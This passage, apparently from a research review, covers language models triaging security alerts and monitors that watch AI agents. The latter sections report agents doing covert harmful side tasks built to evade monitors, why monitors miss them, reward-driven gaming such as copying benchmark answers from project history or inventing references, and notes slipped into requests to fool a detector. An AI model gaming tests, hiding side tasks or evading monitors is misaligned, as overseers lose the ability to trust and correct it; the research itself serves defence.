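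The limits helped, but better alerts mattered more. Without the limits, Gemini 4 would have lost only four more attacks on the same alerts. In one simulation, the final detection rate with Gemini 4 was 37% on alerts from simple fusion and 67% in the complete system, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases. Gemini 4's perfect record did not hold in three new simulations, generated after Canale had settled the design. It lost four attacks, and the system's overall detection rate was 57%.

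### A reward that favoured closing alerts

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to judge alerts. The model learned first from examples with the correct answers, then through reinforcement learning, in which it tried several answers to each alert and received a reward for each answer. The training left out ten of the 26 attack types. In testing, 83 alerts from four of those ten types reached the model.

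After one pass through the examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about held-out attack types and 11% of those about familiar ones. Reinforcement learning raised both rates in all six runs, to 43–86% for held-out types and 14–34% for familiar ones. A second pass through the examples, without reinforcement learning, lowered them to 13% and 2%, and the model still closed 89% of the false positives. However, 56 of the 83 held-out alerts were about emergency access without an outage, so the held-out figures depend mostly on one attack type.

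Canale suggests the reward was at fault. The model got 1 point for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing a real attack, half a point for sending a real attack to a person, and nothing for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it scores (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it on scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40%.

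That is a very high threshold for a closer look, since the bank in the earlier example had reason to phone a customer at a probability of 0.2%. A model might well give a familiar attack a probability above 40% and an unfamiliar one much less. The reward would then train it to close the unfamiliar one.

Canale could not confirm this explanation. The trained models reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example used that figure, so the reported figures did not reveal their real estimates. Raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points should have lowered the threshold to about 15%. In one run, wrongful closures of held-out alerts fell from 57% to 43%, but in another they rose slightly, from 68% to 70%. This is partly because the training method scores each answer relative to the others for the same alert, so a larger penalty often changes nothing.

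### Attacks outside the tuning

The complete system detected 14 of the 81 attacks (17%) from the ten held-out types, compared with 88% of attacks from the 16 types for which Canale had tuned the rules. Gemini 4 made no difference to either figure because it received only the alerts that fusion had raised, about one event in 5,000. It could dismiss those alerts but not raise new ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model reading the logs directly would have detected the other 67 attacks.

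Fusion also missed most of the new attack types. In the earlier ten simulations, tuned fusion without links detected 22% of them, the same as tuned rules, and graph fusion detected 30%.

The held-out attacks may also have been harder to detect for reasons other than novelty. All eight types of container attack, which signatures catch easily, were among the 16 familiar types. Three of the held-out types were data thefts that left traces only in a log whose volume no baseline tracked. After Canale added hourly baselines for those logs, the system found 29 of 39 such thefts in the ten simulations, with no extra false positives. Canale designed those baselines after seeing which attacks had escaped, so this result is not evidence that the system can detect unfamiliar attacks. It does show that some attacks escaped because the system wasn't tracking the volume of the relevant logs, which better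 judgement at the end of the process could not have fixed.

Canale trained a statistical model on labelled attacks to set the weight of each signal. Within the alert budget, the model found 59% of attacks of all types, compared with 45% for rarity-weighted fusion on the same data. It still found 59% when trained on only the first 16 types. Learned weights for combining evidence may therefore carry over to new attacks better than the rules themselves do.

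### From ideal records to real ones

A simulation is good for comparing methods because the researcher knows which events belong to an attack and can change one thing at a time, such as removing the links between people and machines. But Canale's simulated company keeps every log and almost always knows which device belongs to whom, conditions that favour fusion. When Canale withheld the list of device owners, false positives from rarity-weighted fusion rose by 64%. Successes in the simulation are therefore best cases, and a method that fails even under such favourable conditions is unlikely to do better in a real company.

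The simulated staff were also unusually alike. Varying their activity more did not change the ranking of the main methods, but it cut Isolation Forest's detection rate from 34% to 16%. The company faced about 35 attacks a day in the main simulations, far more than a real firm of 200 people would. With one attack a month, even 5.8 false positives a day would mean about 170 for every real attack.

Canale also tested the methods on data from elsewhere. The first set, from a different simulation, contained 70 cases of employees misusing their access. Fusion found just under half of them with only a few false positives a day. But when up to ten false positives a day were allowed, simple baselines found 53%, graph fusion 47% and rarity-weighted fusion 30%. The methods ranked in the opposite order in Canale's own simulated company, so fusion's advantage may depend partly on how the simulated attacks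 leave traces.

Attacks were much harder to detect in real logs. One set of logs recorded 11 days of activity on a single computer, including three labelled attacks. Graph fusion detected all three within minutes but raised 109 false positives a day. With a limit of ten false positives a day, no method detected any of the attacks. Canale did not run the specialised detectors that other researchers have built for such data.

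The other dataset covered 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a team of testers acted as intruders. Baselines found 37% of the 169 intrusions, with 32,000 false positives a day. Even with a limit of 100 alerts a day, the methods caught intruders with only one alert, which covered 19 of the intrusions. Most of the intruders' logins were to machines that the stolen account had not used before. Employees also logged in to machines that were new to them thousands of times a day for ordinary reasons, and there was no second log showing what anyone did after logging in.

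## Language models judging security alerts with known answers

In most of Canale's experiments, the language model had to judge each alert from a fixed selection of events. An investigating model can also search the logs for more evidence. Several research groups have tested such models on alerts whose cause they already knew, so they could count the attacks a model dismissed and the false alarms it passed on.

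### How a model investigates an alert

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABENCH, a test built around an agent that works in a loop. The model reads the alert, writes down what to find out, and runs a command, for instance to list the connections in a recording of network traffic. It then adds a summary of the output to its notes and plans the next step. The loop ends when the model reaches an answer, gives up or runs out of turns.

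*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a model can weigh a guilty explanation against an innocent one. The alert reported a successful email login from an internal address. The model searched the logs, found seven logins to the same account within three minutes, and concluded that a program was probably misusing the account. It proposed escalating the alert, with 95% confidence. A second copy of the model, told to check the reasoning, objected that no login had failed and none had come from an external address. An email program that kept reconnecting would leave the same traces. A third copy correctly closed the alert.

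This resembles the analyst's reasoning about the turf payment, although the model could only search logs and could not ask the account's owner. The model also followed written instructions, which set no fixed playbook but told it to prefer passing on any alert that contained traces of attackers' tools, even when searches found little else. That is a rule, though a looser one than a signature, because the model has to recognise the traces.

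### Real incidents caught, false alarms rejected

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an investigating agent at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases, of which 475 were real incidents and 319 were false alarms. They took 129 patterns from the company's past incidents and staged variations of them in cloud accounts, producing real logs for the agent to search. The false alarms came from activity that looks like an attack, such as legitimate administrative work.

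The agent caught 97.1% of the real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. Its false-positive rate was therefore 26.6% and its likelihood ratio 3.7, close to the 4.1 of the fraud analysts who saw a risk score. It rejected 83% of false alarms about misconfigured systems but only 48% of those about malicious files. The agent's main log records requests to the cloud service and not what runs inside a machine, so the evidence that would have cleared a file was often missing. (The paper's results for the four categories add up to a rejection rate of 69%, not 73.4%.)

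Begimher and colleagues write that experienced analysts catch 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms. They attribute these figures only to "SOC operational data" and don't say how many analysts or cases the data covers. Detection rates from daily work are also hard to trust because missed attacks seldom come to light. No analysts triaged the 794 cases for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the agent is better than people.

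For SIABENCH's triage test, Jajodia and colleagues ran two rule-based detectors over public recordings of network traffic and asked models whether each alert was real.

| Model | Real alerts caught, set 1 | False alerts rejected, set 1 | Real alerts caught, set 2 | False alerts rejected, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
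| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

Newer models have since replaced all four. The stronger models did better mainly at rejecting false alerts, but the samples are small. A model that caught four attacks out of five could have a true detection rate anywhere between 28% and 99%. GPT-5 rejected all 80 false alerts, but its false-positive rate could be as high as 3.7%.

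The traffic recordings date from 2017 and 2023, so the models may have read about them during training. Jajodia and colleagues did not check for this on the alerts, but they did on a separate set of tasks, in which models answer questions about an attack. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 of these questions correctly on cases published after its training data ended, about as well as on older cases.

Both tests also contain a far higher share of real attacks than most security centres receive. If only 1% of alerts were real, about 4% of the alerts that the Amazon agent passed on would be real. At the rates in set 1, 11% of those passed on by Claude 4.5 Sonnet would be. The Amazon agent could still be worthwhile, since it would spare analysts nearly three-quarters of the alerts and miss 3% of the attacks.

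### Why models close real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues found many more missed attacks. They replayed four days of activity from a public dataset and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, investigated each alert in five ways. The simplest method, at most three searches followed by a verdict, did best overall, catching 60% of the attack alerts with only one false alarm. The more elaborate methods used more computing and caught fewer attack alerts, as few as 30%. Canale's models had also closed many alerts from real attacks.

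One common error was to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. With one method, the model closed 99% of the attack alerts for which its searches had returned nothing, compared with 30% when at least one search had returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Some attacks also leave fewer records, which may make them harder to recognise, so this error may not explain the whole gap. Across the five methods, the model closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. It was right 937 times, so the habit looks sound on average, but the other 211 alerts were attacks.

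Asking the model to review its own verdicts made it less accurate. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, usually without finding any new records. In another, it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong.

The model also closed alerts on little evidence. A closed alert may never be reviewed again, so closing one should take more evidence than passing it on. But with four of the five methods, the model found fewer records before closing an alert than before passing one on.

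### Making one model argue against another

To correct these errors, Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA, the system that handled the email alert. An investigator gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. A challenger looks for contradictions and gaps; it sees the evidence but not the investigator's private reasoning. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence. On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA caught 97% of the attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms.

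The argument between the models contributed only part of this improvement. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, always to close a false alarm. The investigator had therefore already caught all 218 of the attack alerts that AIDA caught, with 43 false alarms. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, the investigator alone and the full system each caught 50 of 54 attacks. The full system raised one false alarm instead of five, but used more than five times as much text. When the challenger made the final decision instead of the judge, there were nine false alarms.

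Passing on every alert from two of the detector's existing rules, and closing the rest, would have beaten AIDA on the main test. Those two rules, both about failed web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts (98%) and no false alarms. AIDA caught only one of the other five attack alerts. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that it can do more than match rules.

AIDA's instructions may also have suited this test unusually well. Nearly all the attack alerts came from scans, in which an attacker probes a website for weaknesses, and the instructions warn that a scan may leave no evidence beyond the alert. The researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack scenario. They then tried AIDA, unchanged, on a second scenario with different attacks, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms. That result is more encouraging, but 20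 alerts is a small sample and both scenarios come from the same family of datasets.

### Telling a model that a miss is costly

AIDA's instructions also say that a missed attack costs much more than a false alarm. Such an instruction can make a model readier to raise alerts without making it any better at telling real attacks from harmless activity. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. If H is the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

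d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower criterion, c, means the model raises alerts more readily.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 alerts, ten of them real. It flags 50% of the real ones and 2.3% of the false ones, so d′ is 2 and c is 1. Its developer then tells it that missing a real alert is very harmful. If this lowers c to 0 and leaves d′ at 2, the model flags 84% of the real alerts and 16% of the false ones. That is about eight real alerts instead of five, and 157 false ones instead of 23. The change may be worthwhile if alerts are easy to check, but it only moves the model to another point on the same ROC curve, as lowering a threshold would.

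Experiments outside security suggest that instructions often work this way. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts, the developer's standing instructions, changed models' general readiness to refuse requests more than their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to bias models' judgements of texts also mainly shifted the criterion, although the changes in d′ were not negligible.

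Nobody has tested the cost instruction by itself on these alerts, but the results from Tsegai and colleagues fit the same pattern. GPT-4.1 with the simplest method had a d′ of about 3.3 and a c of about 1.4. AIDA's investigator, before any challenge, had a d′ of 3.6 and a c of about −0.1. Most of the rise in detection from 60% to 97% therefore seems to come from a greater readiness to raise alerts. The challenger and judge then raised d′ to 4.1. These figures are rough because the simplest method raised only one false alarm. AIDA's instructions also contain much besides the sentence about costs, so other instructions may have contributed to the change.

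Different models can also apply very different thresholds when given the same instructions. On the 300 alerts, AIDA caught all 54 attacks with 31 false alarms when running on Gemma4 31B, but only 33 attacks with five false alarms on GPT-OSS 120B. A security team would need to measure the rates of missed attacks and false alarms again whenever it changed the model.

Telling real alerts from false ones more accurately requires better evidence or a better judge. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model to reason about whether an alert is real significantly improved its accuracy. A separate program estimates how likely each of the model's verdicts is to be correct.

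### Attack families kept out of view

A model that starts from an alert cannot catch an attack that raised none. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) had models screen web requests directly. A fast model reads every request sent to a website, closes most of them and escalates the rest for slower, more careful examination. The researchers inserted attack text from seven known families into some of the requests recorded while people browsed 692 real websites. They held out one family at a time from both the training data and the data used to set thresholds. Each detector could escalate 5% of harmless requests.

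One of the families was path traversal, in which an attacker writes "../" in a file name to leave the website's folder and reach private files. ModernBERT, a small language model trained to spot attacks, escalated 99.8% of these requests when its training had covered path traversal and 55% when it hadn't. A simpler model, which learned from short strings of characters, fell from 97% to 2%. ModernBERT still escalated 98% of attacks from some other families left out of its training, so training on known attacks carried over to some new ones but not others.

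ModernBERT's results also varied by chance, and over ten training runs it escalated between 50% and 81% of the held-out path traversal attacks. It gave between 37% and 60% of them less than a 5% probability of being attacks, so a confident "harmless" verdict from such a detector is weak evidence when the type of attack is unfamiliar.

Two commercial models, TypeSafe's Jev and Cloudflare's Clef, did much better, though neither had been trained on the researchers' data. They are decision models, which answer a written question with a probability in a fraction of a second. The researchers asked them whether each request was trying to "attack, exploit, probe or abuse" the website, without naming any kind of attack. Both models escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family.

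| Detector | Held-out path traversal escalated | Held-out Log4Shell escalated | Recent exploits escalated | Harmless twins escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99% | 100% | 98% | 37% |
| Clef | 98% | 99% | 97% | 27% |
| ModernBERT | 56% | 82% | 68% | 1% |
| Character-string model | 3% | 36% | 41% | 3% |
| Standard rule set (2026) | 86% | 100% | 66% | 2% |
| Anomaly detector | 46% | 60% | 11% | not reported |

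Neither the rule set nor the anomaly detector was trained on the attack examples, so holding out a family did not change either one. The people who wrote the rules already knew about all seven families.

A 5% budget is generous, since a site with ten million requests a day would send about 500,000 harmless ones for closer examination. With a budget of 0.1%, or 10,000 harmless requests a day, Jev still escalated between 82% and 97% of each attack family and Clef between 68% and 91%. ModernBERT's best run escalated 6% of the path traversal attacks. But if only ten of the ten million requests were attacks, even Jev would escalate about a thousand harmless requests for every attack.

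The attacks were absent from the data that a website's owner would have used, but they may have been in the training data for Jev and Clef. All seven families are public, and neither model's developer fully discloses its training data. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried to repeat the test with a language model trained before the discovery of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, but that model was too weak to tell attacks from ordinary requests. They also collected nine exploits for flaws published after Jev's release. Jev escalated all nine, and Clef escalated four of the five for flaws published after its own release. Although the flaws were new, the exploits belonged to known classes of attack.

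An old rule can also catch a new attack. A rule set from June 2021, six months before Log4Shell became public, blocked every Log4Shell attack placed in the ordinary part of a request. One of its rules, written for another kind of attack, happened to match the same punctuation. That rule did not apply to request headers, the technical details sent with each request, and the rule set blocked only 2% of the attacks placed in headers.

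To find out what the models were reacting to, the researchers took 62 recent exploit requests and replaced the attack in each with a harmless value. Jev escalated 37% of the harmless versions, while the rule set escalated 2%. Some of Jev's success on recent exploits therefore came from their unusual form, such as a request to an administrator's page, which is closer to noticing an anomaly than to recognising an attack. But Jev also scored every exploit higher than its harmless version, so it was responding to the attack as well.

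Attackers can also add a note saying that a request is harmless. With such a note, Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, escalated 23% of attacks instead of 88%. The note had almost no effect on Jev. A program that kept editing an attack and checking Jev's score got 43% of the attacks past Jev within 300 attempts. When the researchers resubmitted the requests that had got past, Jev escalated them 60% of the time.

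Jev was weakest on attacks that look like normal use. When it could escalate only 1% of harmless requests, it closed 23% of the 35 recent exploits that bypass a login. Many of the exploits it closed resembled an ordinary request, such as a password reset. Whether such a request is legitimate depends on what has already happened in the application, but Jev received each request on its own.

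## Monitors that watch AI agents: misbehaviour nobody listed in advance

Security staff have catalogued the methods of intruders and fraudsters for decades, but an AI agent working in a company may go wrong in ways that no catalogue covers. The agent has legitimate access to its files and tools, and one task can take it hundreds of steps, nearly all of them harmless. Developers such as OpenAI use language models to monitor their agents, but they can't give those models a complete list of what to look for. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) argue in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that nobody can know every harmful aim in advance, so benchmark results probably overstate how safe a monitor makes a system.

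### One model reading another's work

In trusted monitoring, a trusted model reads the user's request and a record of each of an untrusted agent's actions and its output. The trusted model then gives the run a suspicion score, for instance from 0 to 100, and any run that scores above a threshold goes to a person.

In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) set the threshold by the share of innocent runs that people have time to review. Suppose a company's agents finish 2,000 tasks a day and its staff have time to review 20 innocent runs a day. The monitor scores 1,000 past runs known to be innocent, and ten of them score above 62. A threshold of 62 will therefore send about 1% of innocent runs, or about 20 a day, to a reviewer. The company needs no examples of misbehaving agents to set this threshold.

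Choosing the monitor is harder. The most capable model would follow the agent's work best, but it may be the same model as the agent or closely related to it, so if the agent schemes, the monitor might too. A developer has more reason to trust a weaker model, which would be less able to scheme undetected. But a weaker model may not understand what it reads.

Ben-Levi and colleagues tested six inexpensive monitors on 1,037 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6, as instructed, carried out a harmful side task alongside ordinary system administration. Other researchers had deliberately made these runs hard to catch. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of innocent runs, Qwen3.6-Flash caught 52% of the harmful ones with help from conventional security software. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1% of that monitor's flags would be correct.

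To find out why monitors failed, Ben-Levi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 classify 1,200 misses made without the extra help. In 52%, the monitor did not notice the harmful action at all, and in 3% it noticed only part of it. In the other 45%, the monitor described the harmful action but was not suspicious enough, either accepting an innocent explanation or giving a score below the threshold.

Hints from rule-based software helped the monitor notice harmful actions. The software matched known security-sensitive patterns, linked related steps, and compared each action's effects with what the user's request allowed. With these hints, the monitor caught about a quarter of the cases it had previously missed, and it rarely failed completely to notice the harmful action. But in many cases it noticed the action and still excused it or scored it too low.

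Each monitor used one model to pick out steps worth examining and another to score them. The researchers took the weakest pair and replaced one model at a time with a stronger one. A stronger scorer closed 84% to 91% of the gap between that pair and one with both models upgraded, while a stronger picker closed at most 21%. A developer that trusts only one capable model should therefore use it to score the steps and a cheaper one to pick them out.

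Some monitors also improved when the hints warned them how the agent might be trying to deceive them. With the most sceptical wording, GPT-5.4-mini caught 60% of harmful runs instead of 43%. Since the false-positive rate stayed at 5%, the warning seems to have made it better at telling harmful runs from innocent ones, not just more likely to raise alerts. The same wording made the weakest monitor slightly worse. These last experiments used only 200 innocent runs, so each threshold depended on just ten of them.

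### Explicit and implicit misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as prompted judges on 1,505 cases of misbehaviour, each paired with an innocent response to the same task. Most cases are single answers or pieces of code, which are easier to read than a long agent run. The cases fall into three categories, which the researchers consider increasingly hard to spot.

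The explicit cases are safety and permission violations, such as code with a security hole or an answer to a harmful request. In the sycophancy cases, a model gives in to a misleading cue, such as a user saying they are certain that the answer to a maths problem is D. The researchers kept only cases in which the model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong answer with it. The last category is specification gaming, in which a model meets the wording of a task or the test used to grade it while defeating the purpose. In one example, a user asks for three academic references without supplying any sources and mentions that the checker will not verify them, and the model invents the references.

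The monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Explicit violations had the lowest miss rates overall, but individual monitors varied considerably. Yang and colleagues give detailed results for four monitors, all now superseded. Each cell shows the share of misbehaviour missed, then the share of innocent responses flagged.

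| Monitor | Explicit violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49%, 29% | 29%, 25% | 18%, 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1%, 47% | 33%, 21% | 10%, 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6%, 40% | 24%, 18% | 21%, 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14%, 52% | 49%, 14% | 38%, 47% |

GPT-4o-mini missed far more of the explicit violations than of the gaming, but miss rates alone are misleading because they ignore false alarms. DeepSeek-V3 caught 90% of the gaming but also flagged 65% of the honest responses. d′, a measure of discrimination calculated here from the table, is 0.4 to 0.9 for gaming, 1.1 to 1.6 for sycophancy, and 0.6 to 2.4 for explicit violations. Three of the four monitors had their lowest d′ on gaming. One possible reason is that the gaming and honest responses answer the same tempting request, so a monitor that reacts to the temptation will flag both.

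The researchers also asked the monitors to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they reported. With this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 7% of all misbehaviour, down from 15%, but flagged 58% of the innocent responses, up from 36%. Its d′ fell slightly, so the instruction made it flag more responses without making it better at telling misbehaviour from innocent responses.

### Training on familiar misbehaviour

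Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on up to 153,581 examples of explicit violations and sycophancy. The training data contained no specification gaming, so gaming was a type of misbehaviour the model was not fine-tuned to detect. The table shows the results on coding tests.

| Training data | Explicit violations missed | False alarms | Gaming missed | False alarms |
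|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 29% | 49% | 35% |
| Explicit violations in code | 0% | 3% | 86% | 6% |
| Sycophancy in question answering | 21% | 67% | 7% | 89% |
| All training data | 0% | 2% | 70% | 7% |

A model trained on explicit violations in code detected them almost perfectly but missed 86% of the gaming. A model trained on sycophancy flagged almost everything. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains from training do not reliably generalise to unseen strategies. The result was similar for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which missed 43% of gaming in code before training and 78% after training on all the data.

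The false alarms complicate this conclusion. Training on explicit violations in code cut false alarms on the gaming test from 35% to 6%, but d′ hardly changed (0.4 before, 0.5 after). The model flagged less of what did not resemble its training examples, but it remained about as poor at telling gaming from honest work. Training on all the data raised d′ to about 0.9. On gaming in question answering, the same training left misses at about a third and cut false alarms from 11% to 2%. Something useful did carry over to the held-out type, but a developer who deployed the model as it stood would still see more gaming go undetected, and would have to lower the threshold to benefit. These values of d′ are rough, since each comes from a single threshold.

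*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied errors in agent runs rather than misconduct. The researchers took successful runs, corrupted one step in each, and had a language model continue from there. Some of the resulting runs failed, some wasted steps, and some continued when the agent should have stopped. Four small general-purpose models caught between 28% and 70% of these runs, but identified the faulty step and what was wrong with it in fewer than 10%.

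Liu and colleagues think this happens because the models tend to assume that whatever an agent does is valid. In one case, a model overlooked that an agent had cleaned the same object twice, because the agent still reached its goal. A Qwen3 model twice the size did hardly any better. After training on such runs, the smaller Qwen3 model caught 82% of faulty runs and located the error in 54%.

Liu and colleagues also left one field out of the training: tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical world. On those tasks, the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, still rose from 71% to 83%, almost as high as when the training included them. The share of errors located rose from 11% to 38%, compared with 53% for the model trained on that field. Detection therefore carried over well to an unfamiliar setting, but the kinds of error were the same as in training.

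### Comparing groups of agents

All these monitors have to recognise misbehaviour when they read it. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to do this when an agent copied the official solution from a project's history. Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to show people such behaviour without the tool having to recognise it as bad first.

Hodoscope needs runs from at least two groups, such as several models taking the same test. It splits each run into single actions, and a language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out the names of files and projects, so two agents searching different programs for a definition get nearly the same summary. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Hodoscope uses those numbers to place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.

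At each point on the map, Hodoscope estimates the density of each group's actions, then subtracts the average density of the other groups. Suppose 6% of one model's actions fall in a small patch of the map, and the figures for four other models are 1%, 0%, 2% and 1%. The others average 1%, so the difference is 5 percentage points. Areas where a group is over-represented appear in red, and a reviewer can click on the points there to read the original actions.

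It can also suggest an order for reading them. It favours actions with a high density difference that lie far from those already chosen, so the reviewer doesn't read twenty versions of the same thing.

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to compare 15 models on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code removed from a software library. The map for MiniMax-M2.5 had a prominent red patch of actions that read the project's history. The test's designers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it. After the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers removed the history and tested the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 seconds to 1,404, because it now had to write the code itself.

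Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are consistent with a test of only 16 tasks, so each of those drops may be just two tasks and could be partly chance. MiniMax-M2.5's score seems to have fallen by five tasks.

An ordinary anomaly detector could easily have missed this. Actions that exploited the history made up 17% of what MiniMax-M2.5 did on the test, so they would have looked normal against a baseline built from its own past runs. They stood out only when compared with what other models did. Isolation Forest also relies on anomalies being rare.

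The researchers also tried Hodoscope on two sets of runs with known cheating. One set came from ImpossibleBench, whose programming tasks no agent can solve honestly. They compared GPT-5's runs on these tasks with its runs on solvable versions. The other set came from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, where a model called iQuest had exploited the project history. For each set, they counted how many actions someone would read, in the suggested order, up to and including the first clear case of cheating. The table shows averages over ten trials.

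| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope cut the work by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random reading. The outlier detector looked for actions that did not fit the other groups' clusters. It did worse, even though the researchers had used the answers to choose its best settings, because it could not distinguish one-off oddities from a habit peculiar to one group.

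The saving matters most when misbehaviour is rare. On Commit0, the number of actions to read fell from six to one. On ImpossibleBench, where about 1% of actions were clear cheating, it fell from 91 to four. ImpossibleBench was the only set on which comparing groups clearly helped. On the other two, starting with whatever the model did most often worked about as well.

The count assumes that the reader recognises cheating on sight, which Claude Opus 4.6 did not. A red patch may just as well show that one model prefers a different way of finding bugs. In the three case studies, the researchers made the judgements themselves, each in less than ten minutes and with at most 12 actions, and they already knew a lot about how agents cheat on tests. Others had already reported agents copying from project histories on SWE-bench, so the Commit0 discovery was a known kind of cheating on a different benchmark.

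Hodoscope's method gives it blind spots. If every model in the comparison cheats equally often, the density difference is close to zero. If one agent does something terrible once, that single point on the map won't form a patch. Hodoscope is better at finding repeated misbehaviour than isolated acts, so it complements a monitor that scores every run but can't replace one.

It does help developers who want to rely on models they trust. When the researchers used models from 2024 to write and compare the summaries, the first case of cheating still appeared within about four actions. Pointing out what is distinctive seems to need much less ability than judging it.

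### When examples help a judge and when they hurt

People can add examples of the misbehaviour they find to a prompted judge's instructions. Zhong and colleagues did this with six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope on ImpossibleBench, and told the judge that the list was not exhaustive. At a false-positive rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44%, but the rate for GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger judge, fell from 86% to 58%.

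The researchers suggest that the strong judge already recognised such cheating, and that the examples made it focus on particular patterns and rely less on its own broader reasoning. They tried only one set of examples, so another might have done less harm. Still, giving some models a longer list of known tricks may make them less suspicious of everything else.

GPT-5.4-mini's 86% shows that a judge can do well without examples, though it did have some rules. The original instructions told it to judge for itself what counted as cheating, but also said that editing the tests is never acceptable, and editing tests was one of the most common ways to cheat.

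### From cyber harm to misbehaving agents

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) describes monitors trained on one kind of wrongdoing and tested on another. The training data included about 50,000 short conversations in which a user asks an assistant for something related to computer security. The monitor had to answer 1 if the user was trying to cause harm and 0 otherwise. The main test used records of AI agents that either did a coding task as asked or also did something nobody had requested.

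Training on cyber harm recovered 75% of the improvement that came from training on misbehaving agents. If training on agents had raised a score from 60 to 80, for example, cyber training would have raised it to 75. Training on conversations about chemical weapons or on film reviews helped less. Adding cyber examples to real examples of misbehaving agents also helped, and performance was still improving when the cyber examples outnumbered the agent examples 14 to one. This helps developers because they have few records of agents misbehaving.

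Training used only one-character answers, but the models also improved when they could reason before answering. With reasoning, cyber training raised Qwen3-8B's area under the ROC curve from 0.84 to 0.94. To see where such gains came from, Martin and Roger had the model judge each record eight times. Before classification training, it mentioned the agent's side task in only some attempts. Afterwards it mentioned the side task in nearly all of them, and when it did, it was more likely to give a high suspicion score. Scores for innocent runs also rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold.

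A separate experiment, in which the model summarised an agent's run, gave different results. Another model checked whether each summary mentioned the side task and whether it presented the task as suspicious. Training on misbehaving agents made both more common. Training on cyber harm didn't change how often summaries mentioned the side task, but more of them called it suspicious. In the terms used for the fraud analyst, cyber training increased suspicion but not noticing. Every run contained a side task, so the experiment can't show whether the model would also have called innocent actions suspicious.

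Cyber training also caused two kinds of failure, which the researchers call overflowing and sticking. In both, the model seemed to have learned its task from the examples rather than from the question. In overflowing, the trained model also flagged requests about chemical harm and misinformation when asked specifically about cyber attacks. In sticking, the model saw the same kind of conversation but was asked whether the user was French, and it kept answering yes for users who wanted to cause harm. It had answered that question correctly before training.

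Further training on general instructions largely fixed both failures and reduced accuracy on the original task only slightly. A related experiment used 3,000 classification examples with one-character answers and 200,000 other examples with much longer answers. The gains from the classification training lasted when it came first, but mostly disappeared when the two sets were mixed.

Overflowing is a fault in a filter that should block one kind of request, but it is partly what the developer wants in a monitor that has to catch misbehaviour nobody listed. However, the developer has not chosen how far the overflow extends, and reviewers spend time on every flag outside the intended range. Sticking has no such benefit. If a security team changed its monitor's instructions after a new kind of incident, the monitor might continue to apply the old ones.

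### Learned suspicion or more patterns

One could read these results as showing only that monitors learn a wider set of patterns. Cyber training helped most on the test closest to it. The question in that test also helped the model by listing red flags, such as actions nobody requested and final reports that leave things out, so the model could look for such signs without having to think of them itself.

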